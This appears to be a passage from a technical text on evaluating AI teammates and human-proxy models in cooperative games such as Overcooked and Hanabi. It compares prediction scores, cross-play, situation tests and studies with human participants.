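The loss L_Q is lowest for a policy that always takes the most valuable action. At the doorway this policy always gives way, and elsewhere, where both actions are equally good, it may take either. If the action values come from play with people, it still has to respect conventions that affect the score. But it loses people's harmless habits and their mistakes, so it would be a poor human proxy.

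An incomplete reward makes this worse. If the reward counts only soups, blocking someone carries no penalty as long as the soup arrives on time, so the cost-weighted loss doesn't train the clone to step aside as people do, whereas log loss would. Adding the cost-weighted loss to log loss, instead of replacing it, keeps some of that behaviour, but someone still has to decide how much stepping aside is worth relative to delivering soups.

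## How should a policy meant for teamwork be evaluated?

A cost-weighted loss can make a clone a better teammate but a less accurate model of people, so no single score can rate it for every use. The easiest scores to obtain require only recordings. Others require a simulator and partners, and the most direct ones require tests with people, which are expensive and hard to generalize from because people differ a great deal.

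### Scoring predictions

Researchers who model human choices disagree on how to score predictions. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) compared models by the likelihood they assigned to held-out choices, while others in the field use error rates or squared errors. In *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023) try to determine from first principles which score to use.

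Suppose n people face the same decision. Let f_a be the probability that the model gives to action a, and p̄_a the share of people who chose it. Four common scores, all better when lower, are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{error rate}&=\sum_a \bar p_a\,(1-f_a)\\
\text{negative log-likelihood}&=-n\sum_a \bar p_a\log f_a\\
\text{Brier score}&=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a\big(f_a-\mathbf 1[a_i=a]\big)^2\\
\text{squared L2 error}&=\sum_a\big(f_a-\bar p_a\big)^2
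\end{aligned}$$

The log loss is the negative log-likelihood divided by n. The Brier score compares the prediction with each person's choice, while the squared L2 error compares it with the share of the whole group that made each choice.

In an example from d'Eon and colleagues, a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to one of two actions, called "left" here. The table shows this prediction's scores on three groups of people, calculated with natural logarithms.

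| | 6 of 10 go left | 12 of 20 go left | 9 of 10 go left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 6.73 | 13.46 | 5.51 |
| Log loss | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Brier score | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Squared L2 error | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

The model is exactly right about the first two groups and wrong about the third, yet only the squared L2 error is worse for the third. d'Eon and colleagues propose five axioms that a good evaluation score should satisfy:

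1. Moving a prediction towards the observed shares, without overshooting any of them, improves its score.
2. Moving it towards people's true probabilities in the same way improves its expected score on new data.
3. The score depends only on the shares, not on the number of people or the order of their choices.
4. If the prediction stays the same and the observed shares move towards it, the score improves.
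5. A prediction that matches the observed shares exactly scores zero.

The negative log-likelihood breaks the third axiom because it doubles when the group doubles in size. Every score in the table except the squared L2 error breaks the last two axioms. The error rate also breaks the first two, since predicting "left" with certainty would score 0.40 on the first group and beat the exact prediction. Among the scores in common use, only the squared L2 error satisfies all five axioms, so d'Eon and colleagues recommend it for evaluation.

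Log loss breaks the first two axioms only when a model gives an action a probability of zero. If even one person takes that action, the loss is infinite, however good or bad the other predictions are. A near-zero probability can also dominate the score. Suppose 20 cooks stand in the same spot while a soup finishes. Sixteen wait, three fetch a dish and one walks away. A model that gives these actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and one in a million has a log loss of 1.11, and the one cook who walked away accounts for 0.69 of it. Giving each action a probability of one third ranks higher, with a log loss of 1.10, even though it is much further from how often the cooks took each action. Its squared L2 error is 0.33, compared with 0.005 for the model.

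Such differences also appear with real data. Using data from one experiment, d'Eon and colleagues compared two models of human reasoning with the prediction that people play an equilibrium. The equilibrium prediction ranked first by error rate, second by squared L2 error and last by log loss.

D'Eon and colleagues accept *scoring rules* for training. These rate one observed choice at a time and average the results. Log loss and the Brier score are both scoring rules. On any given data, the Brier score differs from the squared L2 error by an amount that does not depend on the prediction, so the two always rank models in the same order, and the Brier score is easier to compute on large datasets. D'Eon and colleagues consider the first two axioms unnecessary for deep networks, for which it is enough that the true probabilities get the best expected score. That is reasonable if the network can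 get close to the true probabilities, but a clone without information about its partner's habits cannot get close to them.

The squared L2 error also has weaknesses. In the soup example, the model assigns almost no probability to a partner walking away. This adds only 0.0025 to its error, although an agent that practised with the model would almost never meet a partner who does so. The squared L2 error also doesn't measure how much each mistake harms the team's performance. In the doorway kitchen, it averages 0.013 for clone A and 0.020 for clone B, so, like log loss, it ranks clone A higher even though clone A's team gets much less done.

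Squared L2 error also requires several people's choices in the same situation. One-shot games provide these easily, but players in a cooking game rarely reach exactly the same state twice. With only one choice per state, squared L2 error is identical to the Brier score, and even a perfect model of an unpredictable person no longer scores zero. Researchers could collect more choices per state by saving a few important states and having 20 or 30 people play on from each.

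### Playing with other agents

The return measures teamwork directly, but only with the partners in the test. For k separately trained agents, the average cross-play score is

$$\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}J(\pi_i,\pi_j).$$

The sum leaves out the pairings where i = j, which are self-play. Agents that score much higher in self-play than in cross-play probably depend on private conventions or on familiar states.

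Agents can score high in cross-play without sharing people's conventions. In the task where two agents must choose the same square, ten agents that all choose the right-hand square score 1 in every pairing, but if people always choose the left-hand one, all ten score 0 with a person. If five agents choose each square, the average cross-play score is 0.44, although the five that choose left would score 1 with a person. The choice of partners therefore matters as much as the scoring formula. Agents trained with the same method tend to share its weaknesses, so a test group should include agents trained with different methods.

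### Tests built from specified situations

An average score can miss failures in rare situations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by adapting a practice from software engineering, where programmers write small tests for unusual inputs. Each test starts an agent at a chosen moment in an Overcooked game and checks whether it does something sensible within a time limit. Some tests use unusual states, such as a finished soup left on a counter. Others use an awkward partner, such as one who insists on delivering a soup while the agent is in the way. A third group requires memory, because the agent can tell that its partner has stopped playing or is moving at random only by using the last few moves.

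The researchers kept only situations where the right move would be obvious to a person, and they varied the starting positions. They also played with trained agents to find more weaknesses to test. A hand-written planning program passed 86 per cent of the tests with unusual states, 95 per cent of those with awkward partners and 75 per cent of those that need memory. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65 per cent.

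Knott and colleagues then compared the test results with average reward across 20 held-out partners, half of them clones and half planners.

| Change to training | Test scores | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting games from states in human recordings | Rose | Unchanged if the agent trained with clones, lower if it trained with planners |
| Practising with 20 clones instead of one | Rose | Rose |
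| Practising with clones and planners instead of only clones | About the same | Rose |

Judged by reward alone, the first change would look useless or harmful, although it made the agents better at handling odd situations.

Short studies with people can also miss rare situations. If a situation comes up in one game in 200, a study of 100 games has a 61 per cent chance of never including it. Knott and colleagues first tried testing robustness with people, but players differed so much that a clear result would have needed a huge sample.

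A list of tests covers only the situations someone thought of, so an agent can score perfectly without being robust. High-regret moments from recorded games could suggest more tests. Leaving out ambiguous situations also leaves out most conventions, because the right move in those cases depends on what the partner expects. But the tests take little effort to run, and they keep the partner in the game, whereas in DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite the other player stops acting. One test with onions at the right end of the worktop would expose the clone that waits at the left.

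### A benchmark with human proxies

To build the human proxies for their Hanabi benchmark, Dizdarević and colleagues trained clones on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online community, then improved them by self-play with a KL penalty. When the two clones for two-player games played with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 11 and 18 per cent of games. The finished proxies did so in 0.1 per cent or less. In three-player games, the share fell from 76 and 66 per cent to 0.3 and 0.2 per cent.

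Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways whether the proxies still played like people. On held-out two-player games, the proxies' first choice matched the human move 63 per cent of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points below the clones they came from. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did, and had about as much information about the cards they played. In one game that the researchers analysed move by move, 88 per cent of moves followed the community's conventions. The proxies also played well with the original clones, while agents trained in the same way without the penalty did not. The researchers left games between the proxies and real people to future work.

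To stop competitors from training against the test proxies, the organisers keep the proxies on a server, limit each entry to 1,000 games per setting, and have released only 3,079 human games. The table shows the results of the organisers' own entries. *Other-play* is a form of self-play that stops agents from relying on arbitrary choices between equivalent conventions, such as which colour to use for a signal.

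| Agent | Two-player score | Log loss on human moves | Three-player score | Log loss on human moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.0 | 1.33 | – | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.4 | 10.82 | 11.9 | 29.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.0 | 3.52 | 11.6 | 5.97 |
| Other-play | 13.9 | 7.81 | 12.9 | 6.40 |
| Clone improved by self-play with a penalty | 12.8 | 0.96 | 14.0 | 0.80 |
| Self-play | 10.2 | 12.60 | 6.3 | 8.60 |
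| Clone | 2.1 | 0.86 | 3.3 | 0.70 |

Ranking the agents by log loss gives almost no information about their ranking by score. The rank correlation between lower log loss and higher score is −0.2 for two players and −0.1 for three, and neither is distinguishable from zero with so few agents.

Averages can also mislead, because Hanabi partners tend to either work well together or fail completely. The 2025 language model DeepSeek-R1, given a description of the conventions, averaged 9.9 points in 100 two-player games. Its median was 0, so it scored 0 in at least half the games and must have done fairly well in the rest.

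### Judging a clone with a clone

Dizdarević and colleagues also trained a best response to a clone of the full dataset, which no competitor can use. It scored 22.6 with the two-player proxies, almost the same as the proxies' own 22.8. But the proxies started as clones of the same data and then improved through self-play, so this agent had practised with something very close to its test partner. Some of the evidence that the proxies are human-like is similarly circular because it comes from how well they play with those clones.

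The problem is worse when the aim is to compare training losses, because a test partner trained with log loss can have the faults the comparison should reveal. In the corridor, for example, a memoryless proxy picks a side at random at every meeting, although each person always keeps to one side.

| Agent under test | Collisions per game with people | Collisions per game with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
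| Picks a side at random | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Goes to the side its partner took last time | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The second agent performs far better than the first with people, but the two perform equally well with the proxy, so a researcher who tested only with the proxy would conclude that memory is useless.

Carroll and colleagues trained the proxy on a separate half of the recordings, but this does not help with anything missing from both halves. If no recorded game has onions at the right end of the worktop, a proxy trained on either half is unlikely to put them there. The results of Knott and colleagues suggest a milder form of the problem. Practising with clones and planners raised average reward, which they think is most likely because the test partners were also clones and planners.

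Human proxies made in different ways have different faults, so an agent that does well with several of them is more likely to do well with real people. The proxies could include a behavioral clone, a planner fitted to human data, and a clone of players from another community.

### Do people rank the agents in the same order?

A proxy with unrealistic habits could still be useful if it ranked agents as people do. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) tested four training methods in five Overcooked kitchens that the agents had not seen. The paper's own method came first in all five when the agents played with a simulated person (a planner fitted to human data). When they played with 20 real people, it came first in every kitchen except the hardest, where people also rated the four agents about equally.

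Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, used a clone as the proxy and then tested two of the four methods, PASD and the older HiPT, with 19 people. Both methods choose among learned "skills", or short patterns of behaviour, but PASD also trains those skills to reflect how the partner plays.

| Kitchen | HiPT with clone | PASD with clone | HiPT with people | PASD with people |
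|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 93 | 150 | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66 | 113 | 136 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 78 | 106 | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 35 | 44 | 40 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 25 | 44 | 20 | 35 |

PASD won in every kitchen, both with the clone and with people. But scores with the clone were a poor guide to which kitchens are easy with people. Both agents scored much higher with people than with the clone in Asymmetric Advantages, and lower in Coordination Ring. Fictitious Co-Play had beaten HiPT in all five kitchens with the clone, but the researchers did not test Fictitious Co-Play with people, so it is unknown from this study whether that ranking holds with them.

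A second paper by the same researchers, *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), proposes a different method and describes a study with 24 people. Its average scores with people for both HiPT and the new method match those in the table to the nearest point in all five kitchens, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

In these papers, the proxy and human evaluations usually ranked the same method first, but they compared only a few methods. New methods also tend to reach human trials after doing well with a proxy, so a good method that scored badly with the proxy would probably never appear in such a comparison.

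### Studies with people

Testing a policy with human partners avoids the problem of an unrealistic partner, but small studies can detect only large differences. In Asymmetric Advantages, Ahmad and colleagues reported scores with a standard deviation of about 20 points, the value of one soup. With that much variation, a study in which each person plays with one agent needs about 64 people per agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a soup. If each person plays with both agents, and their two scores correlate at 0.5, the study needs about 34 people in total.

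When everyone plays with both agents, the study takes longer and some people drop out. Ahmad and colleagues recruited 25 people and excluded those who did not finish both sessions. People who give up may be the ones who found an agent hardest to work with, so a study should report how many left and which agent they were playing with.

People also adapt during a study. Suppose someone habitually puts onions at the right end of the worktop, and the clone never collects them. The team scores 0 in the first game. If the person then switches to the left end and the team scores 200 in each of the next four games, the average is 160. That average fairly describes a long partnership but is a poor guide to a first meeting, so researchers should report the first game separately. They should also vary the order of the agents, since practice with the first helps people play with the second. People can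 also give weak agents extra help, as they did in the Playhouse.

People care about more than the team's score. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained an Overcooked agent whose partner can encourage or discourage particular jobs, such as delivering soups. In a first experiment, with these controls hidden, 59 people compared this agent with a self-play agent. They preferred the controllable agent in the four kitchens where it scored higher, so preference and score agreed.

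In a second experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the agent. They could set the controls of one, see but not change the settings of another, and neither see nor change those of the third. At equal scores, they rated the version they controlled as more effective and more enjoyable than the one with hidden settings. The difference in ratings was slightly larger than the effect of delivering one extra soup. In three of the five kitchens, people tended to have the agent concentrate on one job, even though other settings earned at least as much on average. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people value predictability. However, some participants may not have known which settings scored best after only three rounds with the controls.

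### Which measure suits which use

If the clone will be the teammate, the choice should depend on how well it scores with people, in the first game and in later ones, and on what those people think of it. Cross-play and situation tests are good ways to narrow down the candidates before paying for participants. Prediction scores can help spot a broken clone, but they should not be used to choose between working ones.

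A model used as a practice partner has to be judged by how well people do with the agent it was used to train. Their games with the agent also show how people respond to its plans. If the model wrongly predicts that people will go along with an unusual plan, it will predict these games badly, even if it predicted the original recordings well. Log loss suits this check because it heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to things that people do.

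The most important test of a human proxy is how closely it matches human behaviour, including mistakes. Squared L2 error is the best measure of this where many people have faced the same situation, and log loss can check for human behaviour that the proxy is missing. The proxy should also resemble people while it plays, for example in how often it waits or gets in the way, and its team score should be close to the human one, not as high as possible. Agents tested with the proxy should rank in the same order as when they are tested with people. A convincing check of this needs more than two agents, because a random ranking would be correct half the time with two agents but only one time in 120 with five.
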